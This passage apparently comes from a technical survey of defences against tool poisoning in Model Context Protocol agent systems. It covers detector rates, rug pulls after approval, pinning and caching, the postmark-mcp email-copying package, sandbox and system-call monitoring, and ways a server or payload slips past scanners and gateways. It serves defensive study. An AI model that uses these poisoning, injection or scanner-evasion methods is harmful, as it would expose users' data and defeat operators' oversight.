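| SafeMCP | 98.1% | about 34% |
| MCP-Shield | 93.5% | about 74% |

Xing and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that were correct, instead of a false-alarm rate. The last column is calculated from the precision, the detection rate and the size of the test set.

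Compared with the classifier alone, the full system detected 26 more attacks and raised 26 more false alarms. Two of every five samples in the test were attacks, but a gateway mostly handles harmless definitions, so it would raise more false alarms for each extra attack it detected. At a false alarm rate of 6.4 percent, about four of the invented company's 60 tools would set off an alarm even if all 60 were harmless. The results also depend heavily on the language model. With Llama 2 in the last stage, 38 percent of the system's alarms were false.

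The detection rates probably overstate how well MCP-Guard would work in practice. The test attacks came from the same collection as the training attacks and belonged to the same types. GPT-4 wrote many of them, and others were adapted from public lists of hostile database and shell commands. Training on this collection raised the classifier's accuracy from 65 to 96 percent, so much of its success comes from training on these kinds of attack. The researchers also tested the detectors only on stored samples and left trials in working systems for later.

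MCP-Scan's detection rate depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. It detected 86 percent of the attacks here but only four of the ten poisoned tool descriptions that Zhao and colleagues built, although the two tests may have used different versions and settings. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that when descriptions were designed to escape notice, the best detector against the hardest ones, MCP-Guard, caught only 6.36 percent of them. Another detector, PromptLocate, flagged every harmless description in the test.

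### The same detector at a different time

Moving a detector from a scanner to a gateway doesn't make it better at recognising a poisoned description. Microsoft's toolkit includes a command called mcp-scan, unrelated to Invariant Labs' program of the same name, that developers run before they adopt a server. According to Microsoft's documentation, the command uses the same scanner component that developers can call when a new list arrives. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes MCP-Guard, a separate work despite the similar name, as a form of server scanning, although its developers designed it as a proxy.

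If a set of rules misses a poisoned definition before installation, the same rules will miss it again in the gateway. At the invented company, that would happen 200 times a day, once for each agent session. A model judge can give different answers about the same text, so repeated scans may catch a poisoned definition that the first scan missed, but they also give each harmless definition more chances to cause a false alarm.

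Unlike a scan before installation, a gateway can read definitions that were added or changed after the scan. Comparing hashes reveals any change in the pinned fields, however the attacker words it, but doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The company still needs a detector or a human reviewer to judge that.

To improve detection, a company could use a different detector in the gateway from the one it used before installation. The eight scanners in MCPZoo often flagged different servers, so a second detector may well detect something the first missed, though it will also add false alarms of its own.

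## What happens when a definition changes after approval?

Most MCP clients that researchers have examined start using a changed definition without new approval. An approval or scan covers only the text that existed at the time, and the provider can later replace that text under the same tool name. A harmful replacement is called a rug pull.

The damage depends largely on how soon someone compares the current definition with the approved one. At the invented company, a weekly rescan would leave an average of 700 agent sessions exposed to a changed definition, and a daily rescan would leave 100. A gateway that blocks unapproved changes would leave none, but it would delay many legitimate updates.

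### Remote edits, package updates and replaced configuration files

The operator of a remote server can edit a tool's description at any time, and the user gets no warning, as Totten (2026) points out in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*.

A publisher can also move a server to a different host without changing its name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP Registry and found that 370 had kept their name while their remote address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover.

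If the configuration file specifies an exact version of a local server's package, the definitions normally stay as the reviewer saw them until someone edits that entry. If the file gives only the package's name, the start command may download a newer release with new descriptions. Fixing the version is an easy defence, but it has no equivalent for remote servers.

Keeping a tool at a fixed version does not prevent every change. A local program can download its descriptions when it starts, and a tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 tools gave different responses over eleven weeks although their versions had not changed.

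An attacker can also replace the configuration entry that starts the server. Cursor was vulnerable to this until July 2025 (CVE-2025-54136). It reads MCP entries from a file in the project folder, which developers often share through a code repository. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, added an entry with a harmless command, approved it once, and then replaced the command with one that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command every time the victim opened the project, without prompting for approval again, because it had tied the approval to the entry's name. heise online's *MCPoison* gives the same explanation.

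Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025. When Charikov and colleagues tested that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new prompt. A gateway that inspects tool lists would not have stopped this attack, because the harmful command ran on the user's machine without any server having to send a tool list. Cursor's fix checks the configuration entry, so it can't detect when a remote server changes a tool description but keeps the same address.

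### What clients do with a changed definition

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how eight products, as of 30 September 2026, handled a change to an approved tool's input schema. The test server offered a file-reading tool. Mid-session, the server removed a restriction on the tool and added an argument for a web address, but kept the tool's name and description. It then notified the client that its tool list had changed. The researchers ran four of the products, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation for the other three.

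| Product | Evidence | Response to the changed schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Test and source code | Uses the new definition without comparing it |
| MCP Python SDK | Test and source code | Uses the new definition |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Uses the new definition; an optional check reports the change |
| Visual Studio Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
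| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Not documented |
| Cursor | Documentation | Not documented |
| MCP-Scan 0.4.2 | Test and source code | Gives no warning, because its pin covers only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again when a definition changed. Three are software development kits (SDKs), libraries for building clients, so an application built on one could add its own check. The omission is harder to excuse in Visual Studio Code and Claude Code, which are finished applications.

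The test changed the schema but not the description, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoned descriptions. But an approval that depends on a tool's name would presumably also remain in effect if the description changed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) attributes the problem to the protocol, which ties a user's consent to the tool's name. The paper recommends that clients pin the approved definition and ask for approval again when it changes.

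Buying a gateway doesn't necessarily solve this. Totten's company, Zuplo, sells one that can hide selected tools and log calls, but Totten acknowledged in June 2026 that it did not yet pin definitions.

### How many sessions each schedule leaves exposed

Suppose the invented company runs 200 agent sessions a day, and the operator of one of its servers adds a harmful instruction at a random moment. The table shows how many sessions would read the instruction before the company stopped it.

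| Check | Average time exposed | Average sessions exposed | Most sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan before installation | Until someone notices | 200 for each day | No limit |
| Weekly rescan | 3.5 days | 700 | 1,400 |
| Daily rescan | 12 hours | 100 | 200 |
| Gateway that blocks unapproved changes | None | 0 | 0 |

For the rescans, the average number of exposed sessions is half the interval between scans multiplied by the number of sessions a day. This assumes that sessions are spread evenly over the day and the week, and that each one fetches the altered list rather than reusing a stored copy. It also assumes that the rescan recognises the change and that the company cuts off the server immediately. If a reviewer took two days to respond, another 400 sessions would be exposed. Not all of those sessions would go wrong, since models don't always follow poisoned descriptions.

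The zero for the gateway also assumes that all sessions go through it, and that it compares all the definition text the model reads and withholds anything that has changed. A gateway that only logs changes leaves the agents exposed until someone reads the log and acts on it.

A real attacker would time the change deliberately. An operator who notices the weekly scan could change the description just after it, which would expose all 1,400 sessions. The operator could also restore the original text before the next scan. If the harmful text stayed up for a single day chosen at random, a weekly scan would have a one in seven chance of running that day.

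Frequent rescans can greatly reduce the exposure. Comparing 60 hashes takes little computing, so the company could rescan every hour, which would leave about four sessions exposed on average. However, the scanner would still use its own connection, and a server may send it a different list from the one it sends to users.

A marketplace has far more text to check. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days. Checking all their descriptions every week would take around 2,700 checks a day, while checking only those whose text had changed would take about 39. A marketplace could also limit its checks to tool definitions that had changed, but it would still have to connect to every server to find them.

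*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remote servers from the hosting site Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 percent to 52.0 percent. If a marketplace keeps showing the last good result for a server it can no longer reach, users may mistake an old result for a current one.

In Bharti's data, rescanning only the 5 percent of servers that had changed most often in the past would have caught about 20 percent of the already listed servers that later changed their descriptions. Many of these servers had never changed before, and the method can't rank new servers.

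A scan result can also be out of date from the start. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner of registry descriptions, found that 747 of its 18,543 verdicts, about 4 percent, applied to text that publishers had since replaced. In roughly half of those cases, the publisher had replaced the text before the scan, but the scanner read an old copy of the registry. Bharti has not released the underlying records, so other researchers can't check these figures.

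### When clients reuse a stored tool list

The exposure figures above assume that each session fetches a fresh list. Since the July 2026 revision, servers have to include two fields with the list that set how long clients may reuse it and who may share the copy. McCaffrey (2026) proposed these fields in *SEP-2549*.

The first field, ttlMs, gives the TTL in milliseconds. A value of 300,000 lets a client reuse the list for five minutes before fetching it again. The second, cacheScope, is either "public", which lets a shared gateway give its stored copy to any user, or "private", which rules out sharing it with other users.

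The TTL is only an estimate, and the server may change its tools sooner. A server that supports change notifications should then send a list_changed notification to signal that clients' stored copies are stale, even if the TTL has not expired. Under the new revision, a client receives these notifications only if it has opened a subscriptions/listen stream.

A server built with the official Python SDK sends a ttlMs of 0 and a scope of "private" unless its developer chooses other values, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. A client that receives a ttlMs of 0 fetches the tool list every time it needs the list. If the server sends a longer TTL, the SDK's client stores the list automatically, but by default only in its own memory. Two agent sessions with separate clients would therefore each fetch the list at least once, as the worked example assumes.

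McCaffrey notes that a malicious server could set a very long TTL, but considers the risk minimal because a client can ignore the value. The risk also seems minimal for a company with a gateway, because the stored list went through the gateway when the client fetched it, and the server can't edit the client's copy. The client would have to fetch the list again to receive a new description, and the gateway would inspect it then. A long TTL can even delay a rug pull, since clients keep using the approved text.

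If the gateway misses a poisoned definition, though, a long TTL keeps the definition in use. The company may learn about the problem an hour later and block the server, but the client still has its copy. The Python SDK limits the damage by discarding stored lists after 24 hours at most. A company that doesn't want to wait can restart its clients or clear their caches.

Long TTLs are a bigger problem for a separate rescan. Suppose a server sends a poisoned list with a TTL of 24 hours at 9:00 and restores the original text at 9:05. A rescan at noon finds nothing wrong, but any client that fetched the list during those five minutes can keep using the poisoned copy until the next morning.

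At 200 sessions a day, fewer than one would start in those five minutes on average. But if a shared gateway stored the poisoned list as "public" without inspecting it, nearly every session over the next 24 hours could receive it. The server might not have to wait for the gateway's old copy to expire, because it could send a list_changed notification to prompt a new fetch.

Long tool lists are split into pages, each with its own TTL, and McCaffrey warns that a client may end up with pages from different versions of the list. An inspector should therefore pin each tool separately, since a single hash of the whole list could fail to match even when nobody has tampered with it.

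The caching rules also allow a client to keep using an expired list if it can't fetch a new one, so when a gateway blocks a changed list by returning an error, the agent could carry on with the approved definitions. The Python SDK instead passes the error to the application, which may leave the agent without that server's tools until someone reviews the change.

### What a pin covers

A pin shows only whether a definition has changed, so it can't catch one that was already poisoned when the first reviewer approved it. The definition's hash will match at every later fetch, and a gateway that skips unchanged tools will never scan it again. A company should therefore rescan its approved definitions when it gets a better detector, even if none of them has changed.

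The hash has to cover everything in the definition that the model reads. Ameur and colleagues found that MCP-Scan hashed only the description, so a provider could have put a harmful instruction in an argument's description without triggering a warning. Snyk removed pinning in version 0.4.6. Vercel's optional check covers the description, the input schema and the title, according to the code published on Socket, but the application has to store the approved hashes and handle any mismatch. Those fields don't include the "instructions" text that a server can send separately, so a company would need another pin for it.

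Developers can store the approved definitions with their own source code, where any change goes through the same review as other edits. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a file of hashes that a program compares with the live server. Vercel offers a tool that copies the definitions into the developer's project. The agent then reads the copy but still calls the original server, so a remote edit to a description never reaches the model. As with MuleSoft's stricter option, someone has to update the copy when the provider makes a legitimate change.

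### How often honest definitions change

Blocking every unapproved change is practical only if honest providers don't change their definitions too often. Liu and colleagues traced the histories of 515 servers published as packages and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. The main changes in packages were new tools and edited tool descriptions. Changes to arguments were more common on remote servers, and a pin that covers only descriptions would miss them.

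Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 server packages published between January 2025 and September 2026 and compared successive releases in the sample. A pin covering the description and the input schema would have required 2,004 new approvals for changes to existing tools. In 807 of those cases, only the description or title had changed. Another 907 approvals would have been needed for new tools.

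The burden on reviewers depends heavily on the server. For the official reference servers, the pin would have triggered 109 questions over 337 updates, or about one for every three updates. For popular third-party servers, it would have triggered 1,895 questions over 228 updates, or more than eight per update. A few large changes account for some of these questions. For example, one server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 tools. A reviewer could handle a change like that in one decision if the gateway grouped the questions by release.

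Some non-malicious changes are also worth reviewing again. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands, added an argument that lets the agent choose its command interpreter. If someone had approved the tool with rules written for one interpreter, those rules might no longer cover everything the tool could run.

The evidence about frequency is much weaker for remote servers. Bharti notes that neither that study nor the earlier ones it reviews measured how often live tool lists need rescanning. The official registry doesn't include tool definitions, so it can't be used to measure this either. Within 30 days, however, 3.3 percent of its short server descriptions changed, and 11.9 percent of its server entries changed in some way.

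Kraishan's figure looks much higher, at 51 percent, but it covers only servers that had published more than one version. It counts those that changed their registry entries between versions at any point in their registry history, and they make up 21 percent of all 21,643 servers. Neither study shows how often operators edit the tool descriptions that the model reads.

Nearly all the changes a reviewer sees will probably be harmless. Kraishan scanned the published code of 14,353 servers and found no obvious tool poisoning. The scan can't rule out attacks, because it would have missed disguised instructions and couldn't cover closed remote servers. But it suggests that a reviewer could approve hundreds of harmless changes before seeing a malicious one, and may stop reading changes carefully.

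### Fewer questions, or signed definitions

Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval again only when a new input schema might let the agent do something the old one did not. If a change only narrows what the tool accepts, their program approves it automatically. In their sample, this reduced the number of questions about existing tools from 2,004 to 645. But the program ignores changes to the tool's description, so it would miss the simplest kind of tool poisoning. A company could use the program for schemas but would need a separate check on every piece of text.

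*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign their tool definitions and give each one a version number. The client would use the provider's public key to check who signed a definition and whether it had been altered since. Any change would require a new signed version, which the client would ask the user to approve. The client would also ask again if the content changed under the same version number. Signing would make it much harder for an outsider to impersonate a trusted provider, but a malicious provider could still sign a poisoned definition, and the user would have to spot the problem. A signed definition also gives little assurance about the code behind the tool. In the paper's example, the provider of a wallpaper tool later makes it search the user's documents for financial information. If the provider left the signed definition unchanged, the client would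 have no reason to ask again.

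## What can be inspected only once a tool runs?

When an agent calls a tool, the call produces arguments, output and sometimes error messages that didn't exist when a reviewer approved the tool. A scan of definitions can't cover this text, but a gateway can read all of it as it passes between the client and the server. The gateway can't observe what the server does outside that exchange. In September 2025, users of an email server learned that its developer had been receiving copies of their messages, which the traffic through a gateway would not have revealed.

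### Arguments, outputs and errors

Suppose the invented company approves a tool that fetches web pages. The definition is accurate and the code is harmless. Later, someone edits a public web page to include an instruction for AI agents to send their user's files to a certain address. When an agent fetches that page, the tool returns the instruction with the rest of the text, and the model reads it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The provider has done nothing wrong, so the tool would have passed even a perfect scan. The injected text can come from anything a tool reads, such as a shared document, a customer's email or a database record.

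Error messages can also carry an attacker's text, because some servers repeat part of the failed request. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, called a real server's code-repository tool with an invented identifier. The call failed, and the server returned the identifier in text that a model would read. An attacker who can choose the name of a file or customer account could use the same behaviour to send text to the model.

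A gateway can also check the arguments before the server acts on them. In the experiment with the diverted email, a gateway that allowed email only to known customers could have stopped the call.

Pins don't help with tool outputs, because most outputs are new, so the gateway has to run a detector on each one. Detection is also harder for outputs than for definitions, since a web page or an email can legitimately contain almost anything, including instructions.

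### What a gateway does with an output

The gateway holds the server's response while it checks the text. It first has to collect everything the model might read, which may be in several parts of the response. Tan and colleagues' program gathers the ordinary text of the result, any fields that hold prompts or messages, and the text values inside structured data. A gateway that read only the ordinary text would miss an instruction in the structured data.

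The detector then looks for instructions aimed at the model, private data such as passwords, or both. If it finds something, the gateway can log the output and pass it on, mask the suspicious part, replace the whole output with an error, or hold it until a person reviews it.

Masking works best for data with a recognisable format. Lasso's gateway, for example, masks sensitive data in requests and responses, according to Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026). An injected instruction is harder to mask, because the gateway has to work out where it begins and ends. Replacing the whole output with an error is safer, but the agent loses the page it needed. The error shouldn't quote the suspicious passage, because the model will read the error too.

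Blocking a tool's output doesn't undo the call. If the tool has already sent an email, an agent that sees only an error may send it again. The gateway should therefore state in the error that the tool ran and that only its output was blocked. For tools that send, delete or pay, checking the arguments is more useful because it happens before the action.

An operator also has to decide what happens if the detector fails. Version 1.6 of agentgateway, the open-source proxy in the DZone tutorial, changed the default for streamed model responses to fail closed, so the proxy rejects the content if an outside guard service fails during the check, according to agentgateway's *Release notes*. An operator can instead set the guard to fail open, which lets the content through.

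### agentgateway 1.7.0

Agent Security Index reports that agentgateway 1.7.0, released on 27 October 2026, "makes prompt guards inspect tool outputs by default". The index has not yet tested the software. This description is easy to misread because agentgateway carries both MCP messages and the requests that applications send to language models.

In the version 1.6 notes, prompt guards are part of the settings for model traffic, and a separate setting, mcpGuardrails, covers MCP. If version 1.7.0 keeps this arrangement, the new default probably applies to tool outputs in a request to the model, not to a server's MCP response.

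A guard in that position still scans the output before it reaches the model. It can also cover tools that don't use MCP, such as an application's own file reader. But it only works if the company sends its model traffic through agentgateway and has set up a prompt guard. A company that uses agentgateway only in front of its MCP servers may gain nothing from the new default. To find out, the company can have a harmless test tool return a well-known injection phrase and check whether the phrase reaches the model.

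### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to send email such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an official MCP server on GitHub when another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm as "postmark-mcp". Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes four tools in the genuine server: two send email, one lists templates and one reports delivery statistics.

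Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions of the copy worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's address. Postmark gave the same account of the versions and denied any involvement. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also places the change in version 1.0.16.

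ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If these dates are right, the 15 harmless versions spanned only two days, which conflicts with Koi's portrayal of the package as a tool that developers had long relied on.

Koi's figures for the damage are guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in use, and estimated that the package affected about 300 organisations and copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages.

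The tool definitions almost certainly stayed the same. In its timeline, Koi describes the added BCC and then writes, "Nothing else changes," and Semgrep also describes a single extra line. Neither compares the tool lists of the two versions, but one new line in the code that sends email would not have changed a tool's name, description or input schema.

A definition scan would therefore have found an ordinary email tool in every version. A code scan would have found nothing in the first 15 versions, but it would have had a fair chance of catching version 1.0.16, where the line was plainly visible. Koi reports that its software flagged that release automatically. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but comparing each release with the previous one is a sensible way to find a change this small.

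A gateway could not have detected the extra address, because the server added it after the arguments had passed the gateway, then sent the email to Postmark over a separate connection. The tool list would have matched its pins, the arguments would have contained the recipient, subject and text that the agent chose, and the output would have been a normal confirmation.

Even a firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would presumably have let the copies through, because Postmark delivered them. The evidence was in the email logs, which both Koi and Postmark told users to check.

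The simplest defence was to check who had published the package. Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm, and Semgrep points out that using the genuine one from GitHub would have avoided the attack. A search for signs of a fake account would have found none, because the developer had a real name and a convincing GitHub profile. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have kept out the added line, but users would still have been running an impostor's code.

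After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept sending him email until their users removed them.

### Trial runs before admission

A reviewer can run the server in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, to see some of what a gateway misses. Tan and colleagues built a program for this, now called SandScope, which checks whether private data ends up in a tool's output.

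The program first plants canaries, unique made-up values, in the server's environment variables (where access keys are often kept), in its files and in the arguments of calls to its tools. It then starts the server, requests the tool list and calls tools that seem informative and safe, skipping those whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or installing. It searches the outputs for the canaries, including copies in simple encodings such as base64. If a canary from an environment variable appears in an output, the tool can expose a real key to the model in the same way.

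The program chooses tools by their names and descriptions, so a malicious provider could probably keep a tool out of the test by giving it a destructive-sounding name.

SandScope can run some tools as WebAssembly, a format in which code has only the access it has been granted. It runs most published servers as ordinary programs without this protection, so Tan and colleagues advise also using a container or similar isolation.

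In a test on 30 small programs, SandScope detected 16 of the 18 that had something to find and raised no false alarms on the other 12. Both programs it missed imitated malware that quietly contacts an attacker's server. SandScope can detect hidden connections only when they leave a trace in the output or a network monitor records them.

Published servers were much harder to test. The researchers selected 100 popular repositories, prepared 91 for testing and completed a basic run on 35. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a second, more thorough pass, 33 of the 35 ran again and 12 returned at least one canary.

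Not all of those 12 servers are vulnerable, because the count includes servers that merely repeat an argument in an error message. But in one case the researchers examined, a tool returned the value of an environment variable, which in normal use could have been a password.

The runs also revealed network activity that the definitions didn't suggest in 4 of the 33 servers, including one whose desktop tool tried to reach an outside host. Neither a scan of definitions nor a gateway could have shown this activity. For another 14 servers, the definitions suggested network access but the run triggered none, so a short trial can leave much of a server's behaviour untested.

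Some behaviour appears only with a working account, realistic data or several calls in a row. SandScope makes only simple calls and avoids actions with serious side effects. Malicious code can also stay inactive until a certain date, or run harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. The reviewer has to control the machine running the tool, because an outsider can call a remote server's tools but can't watch what they do.

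A trial of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have found nothing because the harmful line of code was added in version 1.0.16. To catch it in that version, a reviewer would have needed to send an email through a working Postmark account and inspect the email's recipients.

### Evidence from the operating system

A company can also monitor a server while agents are using it, by recording its system calls. A program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A record of these calls can therefore show a server reading a password file even if no MCP message mentions the file.

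For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container, and kept the system calls, the tool list and the transcript of the agent's work. In about half of the sessions, the agent used a third-party MCP server, which the researchers had altered in the malicious cases. The other half covered attack routes such as web pages, files and the user's own prompt, where a scan of a server's tool list had nothing to examine.

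In a test on 1,907 sessions that had a tool list, Cisco's scanner scored 1,871. It flagged 15.9 percent of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3 percent of the other 1,140, so a flagged session was no more likely to contain a successful attack than an unflagged one.

The researchers tested only the text-matching rules in Cisco's product, not its model judge or code analysis. The false-positive rate they reported may be too high, because the 1,140 other sessions include some in which they had altered the server but the attack never took effect. A few of the alarms counted as false may therefore have been about definitions that really were poisoned.

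The detection rate was low mainly because 52 of the 82 malicious alterations changed only the server's behaviour and left its tool list identical to the original, as in the postmark-mcp case. Better rules would not catch these. Many of the remaining 30 used wording that the rules didn't cover.

The researchers also tried Falco, a widely used open-source program that applies rules to system calls. It detected every attack, but only because every session, harmless or not, triggered at least one rule. Falco's default rules are meant for long-running servers, where programs rarely open a command shell or create hidden files. The agent software in this test did such things routinely.

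The researchers' own detectors did far better on the same 1,871 sessions:

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks detected | Other sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Falco, default rules | System calls | 100% | 100% |
| XGBoost, a statistical classifier | System calls, tool list, transcript | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| TabPFN, a model for tabular data | System calls, tool list, transcript | 91.7% | 4.0% |
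| Qwen3-80B, shown 14 examples | System calls, tool list, transcript | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the recordings | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |

These detectors had two large advantages over Cisco's scanner. They had been given examples of the same kinds of attack, and they examined each session after it ended, when the attack had already left traces.

In a harder test, King and colleagues withheld one family of attacks at a time from the training data. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The Llama model scored 0.922 and XGBoost 0.850, while a count of Falco's triggered rules scored 0.572.

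Some of Llama's success probably came from how the researchers built the attacks. For safety, the attacks sent stolen data to network addresses reserved for testing, and Llama could read those addresses. When the researchers hid most addresses and temporary file names and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. Hiding them also removed information that would help against a real attack, so the true score for new attacks may lie between 0.759 and the original score.

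System calls and application records often revealed different attacks. When a server secretly copied data into a log file, ten detectors averaged 0.586 with only the application records (the tool list, prompt and transcript) and 0.976 with only system calls. For instructions hidden in a retrieved document, the scores were 0.906 with application records and 0.703 with system calls.

A company can collect system calls only on machines it controls, which rules out a remote provider's server. King and colleagues analysed only completed sessions, so their method could help a company investigate an attack but would not have blocked one in progress. The method might well have missed postmark-mcp, which sent copies of emails over its usual connection to Postmark.

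Their method also can't detect a server that simply returns false or manipulated text, because this leaves no distinctive trace in the system calls or the tool list. Catching this requires reading the output itself, which a gateway can do before the model sees it.

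## How can an inspector read something other than what the model reads?

A scanner or gateway can correctly judge every definition it reads and still miss a poisoned one, because the model may have read a different text. The server may have sent the scanner a different tool list from the one it sent the model, the inspector may have stopped partway through the list, or the client may have rewritten the definitions after the inspection. A person who reads the right text may still not see all of it, because some characters don't show on a screen.

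Unlike a separate scanner, a gateway reads the reply to the user's own request, but it can't detect what the client does with that reply. That requires a check inside the client or on the client's request to the model, and few clients offer one.

### Lists that depend on who asks

Under the July 2026 revision, a server may vary its tool list according to the caller's permissions, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* gives the example of returning only the tools those permissions cover. The server may not vary the list between connections. But credentials come with each request, so two employees can query the same server at the same moment and correctly receive different lists.

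Suppose one of the invented company's servers has 12 tools, five of them only for administrators. A scanner with an ordinary account receives seven definitions, and its report looks complete because nothing in the server's reply shows that the others exist. An administrator's agent, which can do the most damage, may then be the first program to read the other five.

Clients also identify themselves to servers. Under the Model Context Protocol, they should send their name and version with every request, and they must send their protocol version and the features they support. For example, the server from pgEdge, a database company, reads all of this from each request. A server can use the information to avoid sending replies that the client can't handle, but a malicious one could use it to recognise a scanner and send it a harmless list of tools.

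A scanner can send the same client name as the employees' application, which removes the easiest way for the server to tell the two apart. The server may still recognise the scanner's account or network address, so a clean scan doesn't prove that users receive the same definitions.

Even a single application doesn't always make the same request. Claude Code contains two versions of its MCP client, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*. The newer version uses the July revision with remote servers that support it. By default, Claude Code runs the older version for users who reach the model through Amazon Bedrock or some other services. Two colleagues could therefore query the same server under different revisions, and they might get different answers if the server has separate code for each revision.

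A company can reduce these differences by scanning with the permissions its users have. It needs one scan of each server per set of permissions, rather than one per employee, so three roles and five servers make 15 lists to check. The scanner then needs credentials for powerful accounts, which a malicious server could misuse. The company can limit that risk by using test accounts that have the right permissions but no real data.

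A gateway doesn't need test accounts, because it reads each user's actual tool list. If it pins each tool separately, it can accept a list shorter than the approved one. If a tool has no pin, one likely reason is that the earlier scan didn't cover that user's role.

### Registry entries and running servers

The difference can be larger if a reviewer reads a registry entry or source code and never contacts the running server. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, argues that a server in production may differ substantially from its registry entry because the operator may be running another version, have wrapped the server in another program, or have configured it differently. This is plausible, but Padilla offers it as a reason for testing live servers and doesn't compare any server with its entry, so the study can't show how common such differences are.

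MCP servers can disappear quickly. In four rounds during July 2026, Padilla found 640 of them on the public internet and ran security tests on 414. Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6 percent) didn't answer three days later, which Padilla attributes mainly to short-lived deployments, such as test servers. Some of the 193 may only have been offline briefly, because the study counts a server as gone after it misses one round. But a company that approved one of these servers from an old scan could easily find something else, or nothing, at its address.

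Padilla's program also looked for rug pulls. It requested a server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and compared the tools' names and the hashes of their schemas. Both requests came from the same program, so this test couldn't detect a server that sends one list to scanners and another to users. It would presumably also miss a change to a tool's main description, which is outside the schema.

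Padilla tested 414 servers that anyone could reach without logging in, and 380 of them didn't use OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account. The sample leaves out the servers where permissions matter most, such as those for a company's email or customer database, so the result is weak evidence that few servers vary their tool lists by permission.

### Fields and pages that an inspector skips

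The July revision lets servers use any keyword from JSON Schema, the format for describing a tool's arguments, in both input and output schemas, so text can appear in many parts of a definition. An inspector that checks only a fixed set of fields, as MCP-Scan's pin did, will miss text elsewhere. It's safer to collect all the text in the definition, including text in fields the inspector doesn't recognise.

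Some fields matter even though the model may never read them. A developer can add a setting to a tool's entry that makes Claude Code ask the user for permission before every call, even in modes that normally don't ask. Anthropic recommends it for tools that grant access to something. If the provider later removed the setting, Claude Code would revert to its ordinary permission rules, and some users would no longer be asked. A pin that covers only the description and schemas would still match after the removal. A company should therefore hash the whole entry, although trivial changes, such as a new icon, will then trigger some extra reviews.

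Long tool lists come in pages, and each page except the last contains a marker for requesting the next one. A scanner has to keep requesting pages until it receives one without a marker. This matters more when a gateway combines several servers. Since version 1.6, agentgateway has given the client one combined marker for all the servers behind it, so a scanner that stops after the first page may miss tools from several of them.

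The July revision may also lead some companies to inspect less. Model Context Protocol (2026) promotes it partly by saying that a server no longer needs "deep packet inspection at the gateway". Routing no longer requires that inspection, but checking tool definitions still does.

### How agentgateway missed part of a request

An operator of agentgateway can write rules about the content of a request, such as one that rejects any request containing a certain phrase. To apply such a rule, the gateway has to hold the request body in memory. The maxBufferSize setting limits how much it holds, so that a huge request can't exhaust the memory.

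Guan (2026) reports in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* that, before version 1.4.0, agentgateway passed the rule only the first part of a request body above this limit, without any sign that the rest was missing. The gateway then forwarded the whole body to the server. In Guan's test, a rule blocked a short request that contained a forbidden phrase but let through a long request in which the phrase came after the cut-off, and the server received the phrase.

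Version 1.4.0 no longer presents part of a body as the whole. A rule can now use `request.body` only if the complete body fits within the limit. Otherwise, the rule fails with an error. A second variable, `request.bodyPrefix`, contains the beginning of a long body, which is enough for tasks such as recognising a file type.

The error alone doesn't block the request. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* explains that the gateway treats any expression it can't evaluate as false. The effect depends on the kind of rule:

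| Rule | If the expression is true | If the gateway can't evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Blocks the request | Does nothing |
| Require | Lets the request continue to the other rules | Blocks the request |
| Allow | Lets the request through, unless a Deny or Require rule blocks it | Doesn't let it through, but another Allow rule can |

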